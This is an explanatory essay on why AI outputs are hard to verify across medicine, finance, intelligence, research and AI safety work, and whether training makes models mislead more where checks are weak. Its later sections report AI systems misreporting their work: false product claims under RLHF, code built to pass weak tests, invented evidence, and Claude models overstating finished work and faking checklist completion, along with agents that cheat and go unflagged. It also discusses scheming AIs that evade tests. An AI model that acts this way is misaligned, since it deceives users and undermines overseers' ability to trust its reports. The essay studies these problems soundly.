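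cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency ÷ expert's experience

Feedback latency is their term for how long feedback takes to arrive. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error, which appears when a computer tries to translate a faulty program, to years for a start-up investment. With the same expert at the same wage, a task with a two-year latency costs 104 times as much to verify as one with a one-week latency.

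Experience can lower the cost of verification because an expert who can foresee how things will turn out needs less time. But she also charges more. If she needs half as long as a novice and her wage is three times as high, verification costs 50 per cent more.

A firm automates a task if an AI can do it for less than a human's wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than some budget. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones:

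| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI cheaper than a human | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI dearer than a human | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, firms have good reason to use AI but cannot afford to check whether it does what they want. The measurability gap is the share of all tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. As Catalini and colleagues point out, this gap can hide the danger because the verifiable share includes tasks that only humans can do affordably. Suppose 60 per cent of tasks are cheap to automate and 60 per cent are affordable to verify, but only 40 per cent are both. The gap is zero, yet 20 per cent of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone.

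The model predicts that this zone will grow. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, while the supply of experienced verifiers shrinks because AI does the junior work they would have trained on. In the simplest version, the stock of experience settles at the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If automation halves the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and every verification cost doubles. The model also assumes that AI systems drift away from what people want as the gap widens, unless people spend more time overseeing them. The harm is proportional to the amount of AI labour, the share of it that nobody can verify and how far the systems have drifted.

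Catalini and colleagues include delay in the cost because of what they call the "duration of liability". A partner may approve an investment after an afternoon's review, but she remains responsible for the result for years and will want payment for that risk. The delay is a real cost to anyone who has to guarantee an outcome, but a user can often establish that an output is right without waiting for the outcome, and then the formula gives the wrong answer.

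Suppose the company with 200 outputs a month has a $100 check that catches nine in ten misleading outputs. If it checks everything, an average of only about 0.11 misleading outputs will get past the check before it catches one. This average is the same whether outcomes take one week or two years to appear, because the company learns about the system from its checks. The formula makes verification 104 times as expensive with the two-year delay, although the check still costs $100. Delay does matter if the check always misses a particular kind of error, because the company can then learn about that kind only from outcomes.

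Some work is hard to check even though its outcome is known early. Suppose an AI writes a long program that adds up a shop's daily sales. The program might take a week to read, but each total should match the bank's record the next morning. Under the formula, the program is therefore easy to verify, which is right provided that one wrong total does little damage. When the damage comes at once, early feedback can't replace a check. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* quotes Catalini, who uses the 2010 flash crash as an example of hidden risk. Share prices collapsed within minutes, so feedback was almost immediate, but automated trading systems had failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

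If latency means the time until either a check or an outcome reveals the truth, then it is simply how long verification takes, and the formula is no longer about late outcomes in particular. One could defend the formula with this reading, and Catalini and colleagues sometimes use latency this way. They say that audits and monitoring tools reduce latency, and that we can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding it.

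Huang and colleagues' model has the opposite problem because its verification cost depends only on the effort a worker puts into checking. Her best choice is therefore the same whether errors appear in a week or in two years, unless the delay changes her stakes.

Elsewhere in their argument, Catalini and colleagues do let delay affect the stakes. A firm that deploys AI may bear only a fraction of the losses it causes, and that fraction falls when harms are late, spread across many people or hard to take to court. As the fraction approaches zero, so does the effort the firm puts into verification. This is a better account of delay because it explains why a firm might skip even a cheap check.

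The paper is a theoretical working paper with no measurements of its own, so it doesn't estimate feedback latency, experience or verification cost for any occupation, or how many tasks fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. It takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It cites a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, which fits the prediction about junior work but does not show that anyone has become worse at checking. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder writing in the newsletter *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that some of the economic theory was mainly for show. The prediction that the Runaway Risk Zone will grow depends heavily on the model's assumptions that computing power increases without limit and that verification is tied to human experience.

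### Late truth and missing truth

Some outputs, such as sales forecasts and strategy memos, are hard to judge at first but become easy to judge later. The user can keep a record, hold back part of a payment or limit how much she relies on the system until the results are in. The delay still causes losses, but only until the results arrive.

For other outputs, people never get usable feedback. Acting on the advice can prevent the evidence from being produced. A company that turns down a merger on an AI's advice, for example, will never see how the merger would have gone. Experts may also disagree indefinitely about the answer, as they might about whether a research programme was worth pursuing. Or the outcome may be clear but depend on so many things that people can learn almost nothing from it about the advice, as when a patient recovers after one of several treatments.

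Waiting longer does not help in these cases. The company that would have acted on 96 more misleading outputs in two years will act on another 48 every year after that, and its results will give it no reason to stop. Nobody can apply a penalty, and an apparently clean record is worthless as evidence. The fraud figures have the same weakness, because they cover only discovered frauds. If many are never discovered, the typical fraud lasts longer than 12 months.

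Catalini and colleagues' formula assigns infinite latency to a task whose correct answer is never revealed. Once the cost of verification exceeds the budget, that task is in the same zone as one with a ten-year wait. But someone will eventually learn from the ten-year task, while the other needs a different source of evidence, such as a comparison group or a check on how the AI reached its answer.

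### Judging advice after the outcome

If people rate an AI's answers without seeing how things turn out, training may reward answers that merely sound promising. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rating the answers after seeing an outcome would help. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. When raters judge advice, they have to guess what will happen if someone follows it, and the advice itself influences their guess. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

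The main test used a shopping chatbot that could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask about the features. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and then compared pairs of conversations. Under RLHF it compared them straight after the decision, while under RLHS it first learned whether the product met the customer's need. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

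The researchers scored each purchase separately from the customer's rating. Buying a product that failed to meet the customer's need scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying one that met the need scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. In one set of shopping runs, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, RLHF produced an average rating of 0.97 and an average purchase score of −0.71. With hindsight feedback (RLHS), the average rating fell to 0.41 and the average purchase score rose to 0.18. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The RLHF chatbot claimed that two did, while the RLHS chatbot told the customer that none did.

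Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so their first ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the one that served them better.

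This is good evidence that the timing of a rater's judgement affects how much a trained model misleads, at least for simple advice and the small models in the study. It is weaker evidence about delay, because the experiment compared ratings with and without an outcome and did not vary how long the outcome took to arrive. The outcome was also unusually clear, since it concerned one feature of one product and the answer was already in a table. Showing it to the rater was much like giving her an easy and perfect check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences pass through many stages.

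They also argue that the simulation need not be very accurate. When a small model simulated the outcomes in place of the larger one, the purchase score was still 0.12. They say this is because the simulator is not shown the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting that advice. But withholding the advice only stops the chatbot from influencing the verdict. If nobody yet knows whether a two-year strategy will work, a simulator's prediction is only a guess, and training on such guesses would teach the chatbot to agree with them.

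Their mathematical result has a similar limit. It shows that ratings approach the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. The error shrinks with each extra step because the calculation discounts the future, so later harm counts for less. When the worst effects of advice appear in the tenth year, a rater who looks one year ahead would be nearly right about it only if those effects hardly mattered.

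## Which deployment settings are hard to check, slow to show errors, or both?

Verification cost and feedback delay vary separately, so the table below sorts work by both into four groups. A check counts as cheap if the person relying on the output can do it, or pay someone to do it, for well under half the cost of the work itself. The truth appears soon if she learns it before making many more decisions of the same kind and while she can still change course.

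| | Truth appears soon | Truth appears late |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | A small function with good tests | A legal citation |
| Costly to check | A short-range forecast | Retirement planning, treatment of chronic illness, policy analysis, research on AI safety |

Suppose a programmer would need half an hour to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. If she already has good tests, she can check such a function in seconds. Without them, checking takes much longer relative to writing the function herself. Good tests also reveal errors immediately, whereas without them a function that fails only on 29 February can seem to work for up to four years.

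*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) classifies coding as easy to check, along with mathematical proofs, which a program such as Lean can check, and web links, which a user can click. This category covers any task that is easier to check than to solve, so it would include one that takes 90% as much effort to check as to solve. Clicking a link shows only that the page exists, and the user has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

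A lawyer can look up a cited case in a database in a couple of minutes and read the relevant passage in perhaps ten more. If she doesn't, any mistake in the citation may surface weeks later, when the other side or the judge looks for the case, as has happened with citations that an AI made up. In a letter of advice that never reaches a court, the mistake may not surface for years.

Short-range forecasts are hard to check in advance but quick to show errors. A baker who relies on an AI's forecast of tomorrow's sales can check it tonight only by making another forecast, which takes as much work as the first. By closing time tomorrow, she knows how many loaves are left. She learns little from one day, since a good forecast can miss by chance, but she soon has many days to judge by. Suppose the AI gives a range each day and claims to be 90 per cent sure that sales will fall within it, but they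 do so on only 21 of 30 days. A forecaster who was right 90 per cent of the time would do that badly in about one month in 500, so after a month the baker has good reason to distrust the AI. If the forecasts were yearly, the same evidence would take 30 years to collect.

Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of AI because people could verify the output in seconds. That seems right for images and short code, but a chatbot's answer about pension rules takes seconds to read and much longer to verify. To the extent that they are right, most people's experience of AI comes from the settings in the top row of the table and is a poor guide to those in the bottom row.

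### Medicine

A patient who asks a chatbot whether to change her blood-pressure tablets can rarely judge the answer herself. A doctor can, but a proper second opinion means taking her history again, reading her test results and often examining her. That is most of what a first consultation involves, so the cost ratio is close to 1. Even for a single scan, the ratio can be well above 0.5, as in the radiology example from Huang and colleagues.

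Other medical outputs are easy to check. A pharmacist can compare a dose with the recommended range in under a minute, and a blood test can confirm a suspected thyroid problem within days.

Treatment for chronic illness is harder to check because the results that matter take so long to appear. Someone with type 2 diabetes may take a drug for decades to prevent damage to her eyes, kidneys and heart. A blood test shows how well she has controlled her blood sugar over the past two or three months, but the damage takes years to develop. Doctors rely on early measures like this one, which usually help.

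Early measures are occasionally badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because those heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. An AI that had learned from the early measure alone would have confidently recommended them, and each patient's next heart tracing would have appeared to confirm the recommendation.

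A patient may learn almost nothing about whether medical advice helped her, even after following it for ten years. Suppose a drug lowers her ten-year risk of a heart attack from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. If she takes it and stays well, she would probably have stayed well without it. Only a comparison of many patients can reveal the benefit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 1,800 people for ten years, half of them taking the drug.

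The most practical way to check treatment advice is to compare it with past trials and the guidelines based on them. This works well for a patient who resembles the people in the trials, and less well for one with three illnesses and eight prescriptions. The patient suffers most of the harm if the advice is wrong, and some of it may be permanent. The doctor may face a complaint, but only if someone connects the harm to advice given years earlier.

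### Personal finance

A retirement plan contains several claims that are easy to check. Anyone can redo the compound interest in a spreadsheet, find a fund's fee in its documents or look up a tax allowance on a government website. The errors in Lijo's experiment with company filings were also easy to check, because a reader could verify each figure by glancing at the filing.

Checking a fund's fee is worth the few minutes it takes. A saver who invests $100,000 for 30 years at 6 per cent ends up with about $574,000. If her fund charges one percentage point more, she ends up with about $432,000, though the difference is barely visible in any one year. Noticing the fee and switching funds after ten years still leaves her about $52,000 behind at the end, and switching after 25 years leaves her about $121,000 behind.

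The rest of the plan is much harder to check. How much risk she should take, what returns to expect and when she can afford to stop working all depend on her income, debts, health and family. A second adviser would have to go through everything again, and he would still be guessing about the markets.

Nor will the results settle the matter. Suppose an AI chooses funds that do worse than a simple index fund by an average of one percentage point a year, but the gap in any single year has a standard deviation of five points. After T years, her estimate of the average gap is uncertain by about:

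5 ÷ √T percentage points

Statisticians often want an effect to be at least twice as large as its uncertainty before they take it seriously. For a one-point shortfall, the uncertainty, 5 ÷ √T, must fall to half a point, which takes 100 years. At 65 the saver still won't know how much the advice cost her, even though she knows exactly how much money she has. She bears the whole loss, and it is too late to make up for it by saving more, as she could have done at 35.

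She makes this kind of decision only a few times in her life, but an AI system may give many people the same advice before anyone finds fault with it. If it steered 100,000 savers into the fund with the higher fee, they would lose about $14 billion in total over the 30 years. A human adviser who gave the same advice might have a few hundred clients. Pooling the savers' results would reveal poor fund choices sooner only if they held different investments, because people in the same fund all share its good and bad years.

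### Intelligence and policy analysis

Secrecy makes an intelligence assessment hard to check. A reviewer needs security clearance, access to the same reports and knowledge of the country concerned. The reviewer is therefore usually another analyst in the same agency, who may share the first analyst's assumptions.

If an assessment takes two weeks to write, a colleague might confirm in a day that the quotations match their sources. To judge whether the conclusion is right, she would have to redo much of the assessment, looking for reports the writer left out and considering other explanations for the ones the writer cited.

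In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and in the autumn of 2004 the inspectors who had searched the country reported that they had found no stockpiles. The error took two years to come to light, and it did so through an invasion that the assessment had helped to justify. Iraqi civilians and the soldiers on both sides suffered most, and they had no chance to check the assessment.

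Sometimes even a visible outcome does not settle whether a prediction was right. If a government moves troops to a border because an analyst predicts an attack, and no attack comes, the analyst may have been wrong or the troops may have deterred an attack.

More people can usually review analysis of domestic policy, because the evidence is public, but its predictions can still be hard to check. Suppose an AI writes a memo predicting that a job-training scheme will raise employment. Checking this requires knowing how many trainees would have found work without the scheme. A randomised trial could estimate that, but it would take years and cost far more than the memo, so the cost ratio would be well above 1.

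Results in social science have long been hard to verify. *LLM verification* (2025) contrasts economics with mathematics and machine learning, where even someone entirely unqualified who makes a breakthrough can verify it. Readers who can't verify a result tend to rely on the author's reputation. The essay quotes Ryan Briggs's prediction that language models will make reputation matter more, because there will be too much to read, and that this will hurt junior researchers most. It responds that the models may turn out to be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, which would make a good paper by an unknown author easier to recognise. That could make policy analysis easier to check for faulty reasoning, although no referee can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

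### Scientific research

In research, we can see more directly what it takes to check an AI's work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model that works with tables can detect a change in the character of its data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate computing credits. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

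The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault themselves, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents supplied a script that made it easy to reproduce all their results, but running it would not have exposed the mistake, because the results did not support the conclusion.

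Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, but the reviewers could work that fast only because they had already spent months researching the same questions. If the original research took 60 working days and the review took three, the ratio of review time to research time would be 0.05. The ratio would be far higher for someone new to the question, who would first have to learn much of what the reviewers already knew.

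Rejecting a paper also takes less work than confirming one, because a single fatal flaw is enough to reject it, while a reviewer who vouches for it has to be satisfied with every important step. Both of these papers were poor, and AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws. The reviewer built into the agents' set-up did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

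Ordinary peer review takes less effort and catches fewer errors. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run of the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

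None of this shows deception. The agents dropped attractive claims when the results went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented experiments to make a stronger case. Subagents (agents given part of the work) invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check and caught each one. The experiment is evidence about how much effort checking takes, and it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and already had their own answers to the questions, and some of the experiment's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, when the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in much the same ways.

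When reviewers miss an error, it can go uncorrected for years. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 1998 and did not retract it until 2010. By then many parents had refused the vaccine, which put their children at risk.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some fields correct their errors faster than others because their hypotheses are easier to test. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to abandon the idea. Researchers have been less successful at correcting errors in psychology, where conclusive tests are harder to design.

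A single project can contain work from all four groups. A script that recomputes an average is easy to check, and its errors show at once. A reference to an earlier paper is also easy to check, but a wrong one may go unnoticed in print for years. A prediction about next week's experiment is hard to verify now but easy once the experiment is run. Whether the whole line of research was worth pursuing may remain unclear for decades. It therefore makes little sense to call "science" or "medicine" dangerous as a whole.

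### Research on AI safety

People can wait to see whether most research results hold up, but waiting is dangerous when the research is about whether a powerful AI is safe, because an error may show up as a disaster.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a future in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, keeping them safe and deciding strategy. It singles out safety research and strategy as hard to check because this work is open-ended, depends on difficult conceptual judgements and brings little useful feedback. Experts also disagree strongly about what should be done, so there is no agreed answer to compare an AI's against.

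When nobody can check an AI's work on a task, problems begin before anyone uses the output, because the developer can't directly train the AI to do that task well or test whether the training worked. The developer has to train and test it on other tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over. If it doesn't, an AI that does poor safety research may help to build a successor that does worse.

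Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in more detail why such research is hard to check. They imagine AI agents helping to estimate the probability that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Researchers can't safely test this by putting a dangerous AI in charge of something important, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system.

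Reviewers also have to combine the results of different tests. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous AI 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose that all five fail whenever the AI can tell it is being tested, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it can. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10 per cent, more than 300 times as high. A reviewer could check each of the five reports, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident that the AI is safe.

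Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval doesn't remove the errors that reviewers miss. AI agents also share training data and often the same underlying model, so a second agent asked to check the first may miss the same errors. This argument applies even if the agents aren't scheming, which Redwood Research also treats as a separate problem.

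Research that aims to make AI more capable is easier to check, because a developer can train a model, measure its score on a test and try again. Much of safety research is also practical work, such as writing code and running experiments, but it can involve small judgements that are easy to miss. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under examination can see that it is in a test. That would make the result worthless, even though the program would run perfectly.

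Redwood Research is still fairly hopeful. It tentatively estimates an over 90 per cent chance that AIs would manage these risks successfully, given a good starting point and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. It expects that experiments could settle many of the experts' disagreements, and that the first AIs to take over this work could improve on their own weaknesses. But the estimate assumes that the AIs start out well aligned, which people would have to establish using the same imperfect tests.

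The case for treating safety research as a high-risk setting therefore rests on what could go wrong, given how the work is done and what depends on it. There is much less direct evidence for this case than the history of medicine provides for medical settings.

### Other reasons why checking is hard

More money would make some of these tasks easy to check but would do almost nothing for others. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task verifiable for training an AI: people agree on what a good answer is, they can check an answer within seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. Of these, only speed and scale depend mainly on money.

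*Benchmarking Real Work* adds that a task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved it. Paying a reviewer for another week may solve the second problem but not the first.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version, which sorts tasks by what would settle the answer. For a "fully verifiable" task, such as a sum, the request alone determines it. For an "ideally verifiable" task, some further information is needed. If x is the request and c is the missing information, an answer y is correct when:

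y = g(x, c)

Here g is the rule that gives the right answer once both are known. Anyone who has c can check y quickly, even if c was very hard to find. For a legal citation, c is the text of the case, which is in a database. For a retirement plan, c includes the next 30 years of market returns. "Unverifiable" tasks have no efficient check of this kind, and people may disagree about the answer no matter how much they know.

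This classification doesn't measure how much work an answer takes. According to the paper, a request can completely determine its answer even when the answer would take impossibly long to compute. In an extreme case, every computer program either stops or runs forever, but no general method can determine which for all programs.

Each source of difficulty calls for a different remedy:

| Why the output is hard to check | Example | What would help |
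|---|---|---|
| A check takes a lot of skilled time | A long program without tests | Money or better tools |
| The answer depends on future events | A retirement plan | Time |
| Chance affects the outcome | One patient's treatment | Results from many similar cases |
| Nobody has settled the goal | A plan to "improve" a neighbourhood | A decision about what matters |
| Experts disagree about what is good | A research agenda for AI safety | New evidence, in some cases |
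| Experts agree but are wrong | The aether | A test that doesn't rely on their judgement |

An organisation that considers only how much work checking takes may respond to all of these settings by hiring more reviewers. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief, ten of them will reach the same wrong verdict as one, but with more confidence.

A task's place in the table can also change as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models on reproducing a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows, while a judge sees only six of its pixels. The author graded each attempt against 14 requirements. The earliest models' code was so wrong that there was almost nothing to grade, while most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially succeeded. The author concludes that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023 mainly because the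 attempts were so bad.

That may be true of some other tasks, but this one was a reproduction, so the author could base the 14 requirements on the original paper's description of what a correct version should do. Nobody has such a list for an open question. Better attempts can also take longer to check. The earliest code was obviously useless, but GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right and had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate.

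Product design also affects how hard output is to check. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, argues that developers should design AI products so that people can easily verify the output, because otherwise users may have to redo the work from scratch. A research summary that links each claim to the right page of its source is much easier to check than one without links. The same approach would help a saver check her fund's fee, but no design can show her how the markets will perform.

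### Stakes and reversibility

Most work in the bottom-right corner of the table is not especially dangerous. An AI might write a weak policy memo that nobody acts on, or a mistaken research paper that nobody reads. Which settings matter most also depends on how much people would lose and whether they could recover it.

| Setting | Possible loss from one misleading output | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
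| A baker's daily forecast | Some unsold bread | No, but she can adjust the next day |
| A legal citation | A fine or a lost argument | Often, if someone corrects it before the ruling |
| A retirement plan | Part of a household's income in old age | Partly, if they find out early |
| Treatment of a chronic illness | Disability or death | Often not |
| An intelligence assessment before a war | Many lives | No |
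| A safety assessment of a powerful AI | Possibly a catastrophe | Possibly not |

High stakes can also make a task urgent even when it is cheap to check and shows errors soon. A wrong dose from a hospital drip may kill a patient within minutes, even if someone notices the mistake quickly. Checking each dose before it is given is worthwhile even when fatal errors are extremely rare. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches nine in ten fatal errors, and we count a death as a loss of $10 million. Checking then pays for itself if more than about one dose in nine million would be fatal.

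For chronic illness, the stakes are similar but no such check exists. A hospital can compare the AI's advice with guidelines and change its practice when new trials appear, but the change comes too late for patients it has already treated. Mistakes in retirement planning are less urgent for any one household, since people can usually adjust their spending or work longer. They become more serious when a single system advises a large share of a country's savers, because those savers will all discover the problem at about the same age.

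An intelligence assessment can do more harm than either, but governments rarely make decisions as large as going to war, and they can ask for other opinions first. A mistaken safety assessment of a powerful AI could be worse. People everywhere share the risk, though the revenue goes to the company that deploys the AI. If the AI gains enough control to prevent its own correction, people may never be able to fix the mistake, even after they discover it.

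## Do AI systems mislead more where checking is hard?

People miss more false outputs when checking is hard, so hard-to-check settings would be dangerous even if AI systems misled people equally often everywhere. The danger is greater if the systems also mislead people more often in those settings.

It is difficult to test whether AI systems mislead more where checking is hard, because work that is hard to check is often also hard to do. An AI will probably make more honest errors in a research plan than in a sudoku, so a higher rate of false outputs in research plans would not show that it deceives people more there.

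### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly, whether the grader is a person, another model or a program that runs tests. A flaw that the grader misses doesn't lower the score.

Suppose a model can't finish part of a task. If it admits this, it gets 0.3 points for the rest of the work. If it claims to have finished, it gets 1 point when the grader believes the claim and nothing when the grader doesn't. If graders catch a share d of false claims, a false claim earns an average of:

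1 − d

A false claim earns more than 0.3 points on average whenever graders catch fewer than 70 per cent of false claims. For a program with good tests, they might catch 95 per cent, so a false claim earns only 0.05 points and training discourages it. For a literature review, they might catch 20 per cent, so a false claim earns 0.8 points and training makes false claims more common. This happens without the model calculating anything, unlike the deceiver in the inspection game.

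The developer could deduct points for each false claim that graders catch. For the literature review, admitting the gap would score higher only if the deduction exceeded 2.5 points. But graders who struggle to spot false claims will also mistake some honest work for false, and such a large deduction would punish that work.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* describes the beneficial side of this process. Its "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. With a fast and reliable check, an AI can make a huge number of attempts in training and learn from each. One of Wei's examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A bad answer can't score well by looking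 good, because the score depends on whether the hexagons actually fit.

Wei doesn't discuss deception, but his law implies that models should be worse at work that is hard to check, because training teaches them less about it. It also implies that they should learn to satisfy whatever unreliable check the graders use. The first effect leads to honest errors and the second to deception, but a user sees only that more of the outputs are wrong.

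The argument also assumes that habits from training carry over to everyday use, where the people checking are different. A developer could pay specialists to check legal memos thoroughly during training, and the model might then be honest with a client who can't check them. A model that learned to oversell literature reviews might also oversell code to a user who can easily test it. If the argument is right, deception depends on how hard checking was for the graders, and the user's difficulty matters only if it is correlated with theirs.

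### Training with a weak check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They first found that people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. So although each problem had an average of 34 tests available, they gave a model full marks in training if its program passed the two easiest.

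Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. The later programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

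Another model answered questions about stories several thousand words long and argued for its answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Training the model with one automated grader raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Training it with another raised the share from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The trained model picked out favourable evidence or invented it.

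Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each story to roughly its first 480 tokens (words or parts of words), which removed the information needed to answer the question in about 87 per cent of cases. The automated graders never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

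Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with a newer model and gave both the model and the grader the full text of the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because people in a hurry can't check long texts either. But Wen's paper hadn't mentioned this, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions the model has no way to answer.

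The corrected experiment fits the training argument, since the model learned to be right once the grader could tell right from wrong. But the model had also gained access to the story, which alone would have made it more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance as the grader's scores rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up. They did not repeat the tests on people, so their results don't show whether wrong answers became more convincing.

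The programming experiment had milder faults. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that training. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they argue that the original experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

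### One heavy user's experience

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes its author's experience working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had done and left out problems. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and on work that a program couldn't easily check.

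In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one task while waiting for another. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked whether it had actually converted the program, it answered that it hadn't.

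In another case, a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, but the AI reported that the job was done. When asked to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the project without mentioning it.

The parts the model skipped were usually harder to do and harder to check with a program. This is close to what the training argument predicts. Lack of ability could explain why the model skipped them, but not why the report left them out.

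Many of these omissions were easy to uncover. The author never saw one of Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and when asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually admitted at once that it had not. But a user has to suspect something before she asks, and a long report full of ticked boxes gives her little reason for suspicion. Stricter rules didn't fully solve the problem. When the author required the model to declare that it had gone through a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes declared this without having gone through the checklist.

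The write-ups misled other AI models too. The author had several agents try to raise the same score by different methods, then asked another model to compare and combine the methods. One agent had blatantly cheated, but the model comparing them didn't point this out, and the author wasted time refining the combined version. The model immediately confirmed the cheating when asked directly. Some reviewer models missed cheating even when the author told them exactly what kind to look for. Agents that cheated also tended to get less done while appearing to do better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress.

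The author suggests that training rewarded a loose set of habits that make work look successful, mainly because graders couldn't properly judge tasks that were hard to check. On this view, the models may be doing something like motivated reasoning, and have no secret plan. The author presents these explanations as guesses, and often couldn't tell whether a failure came from bad habits or lack of skill.

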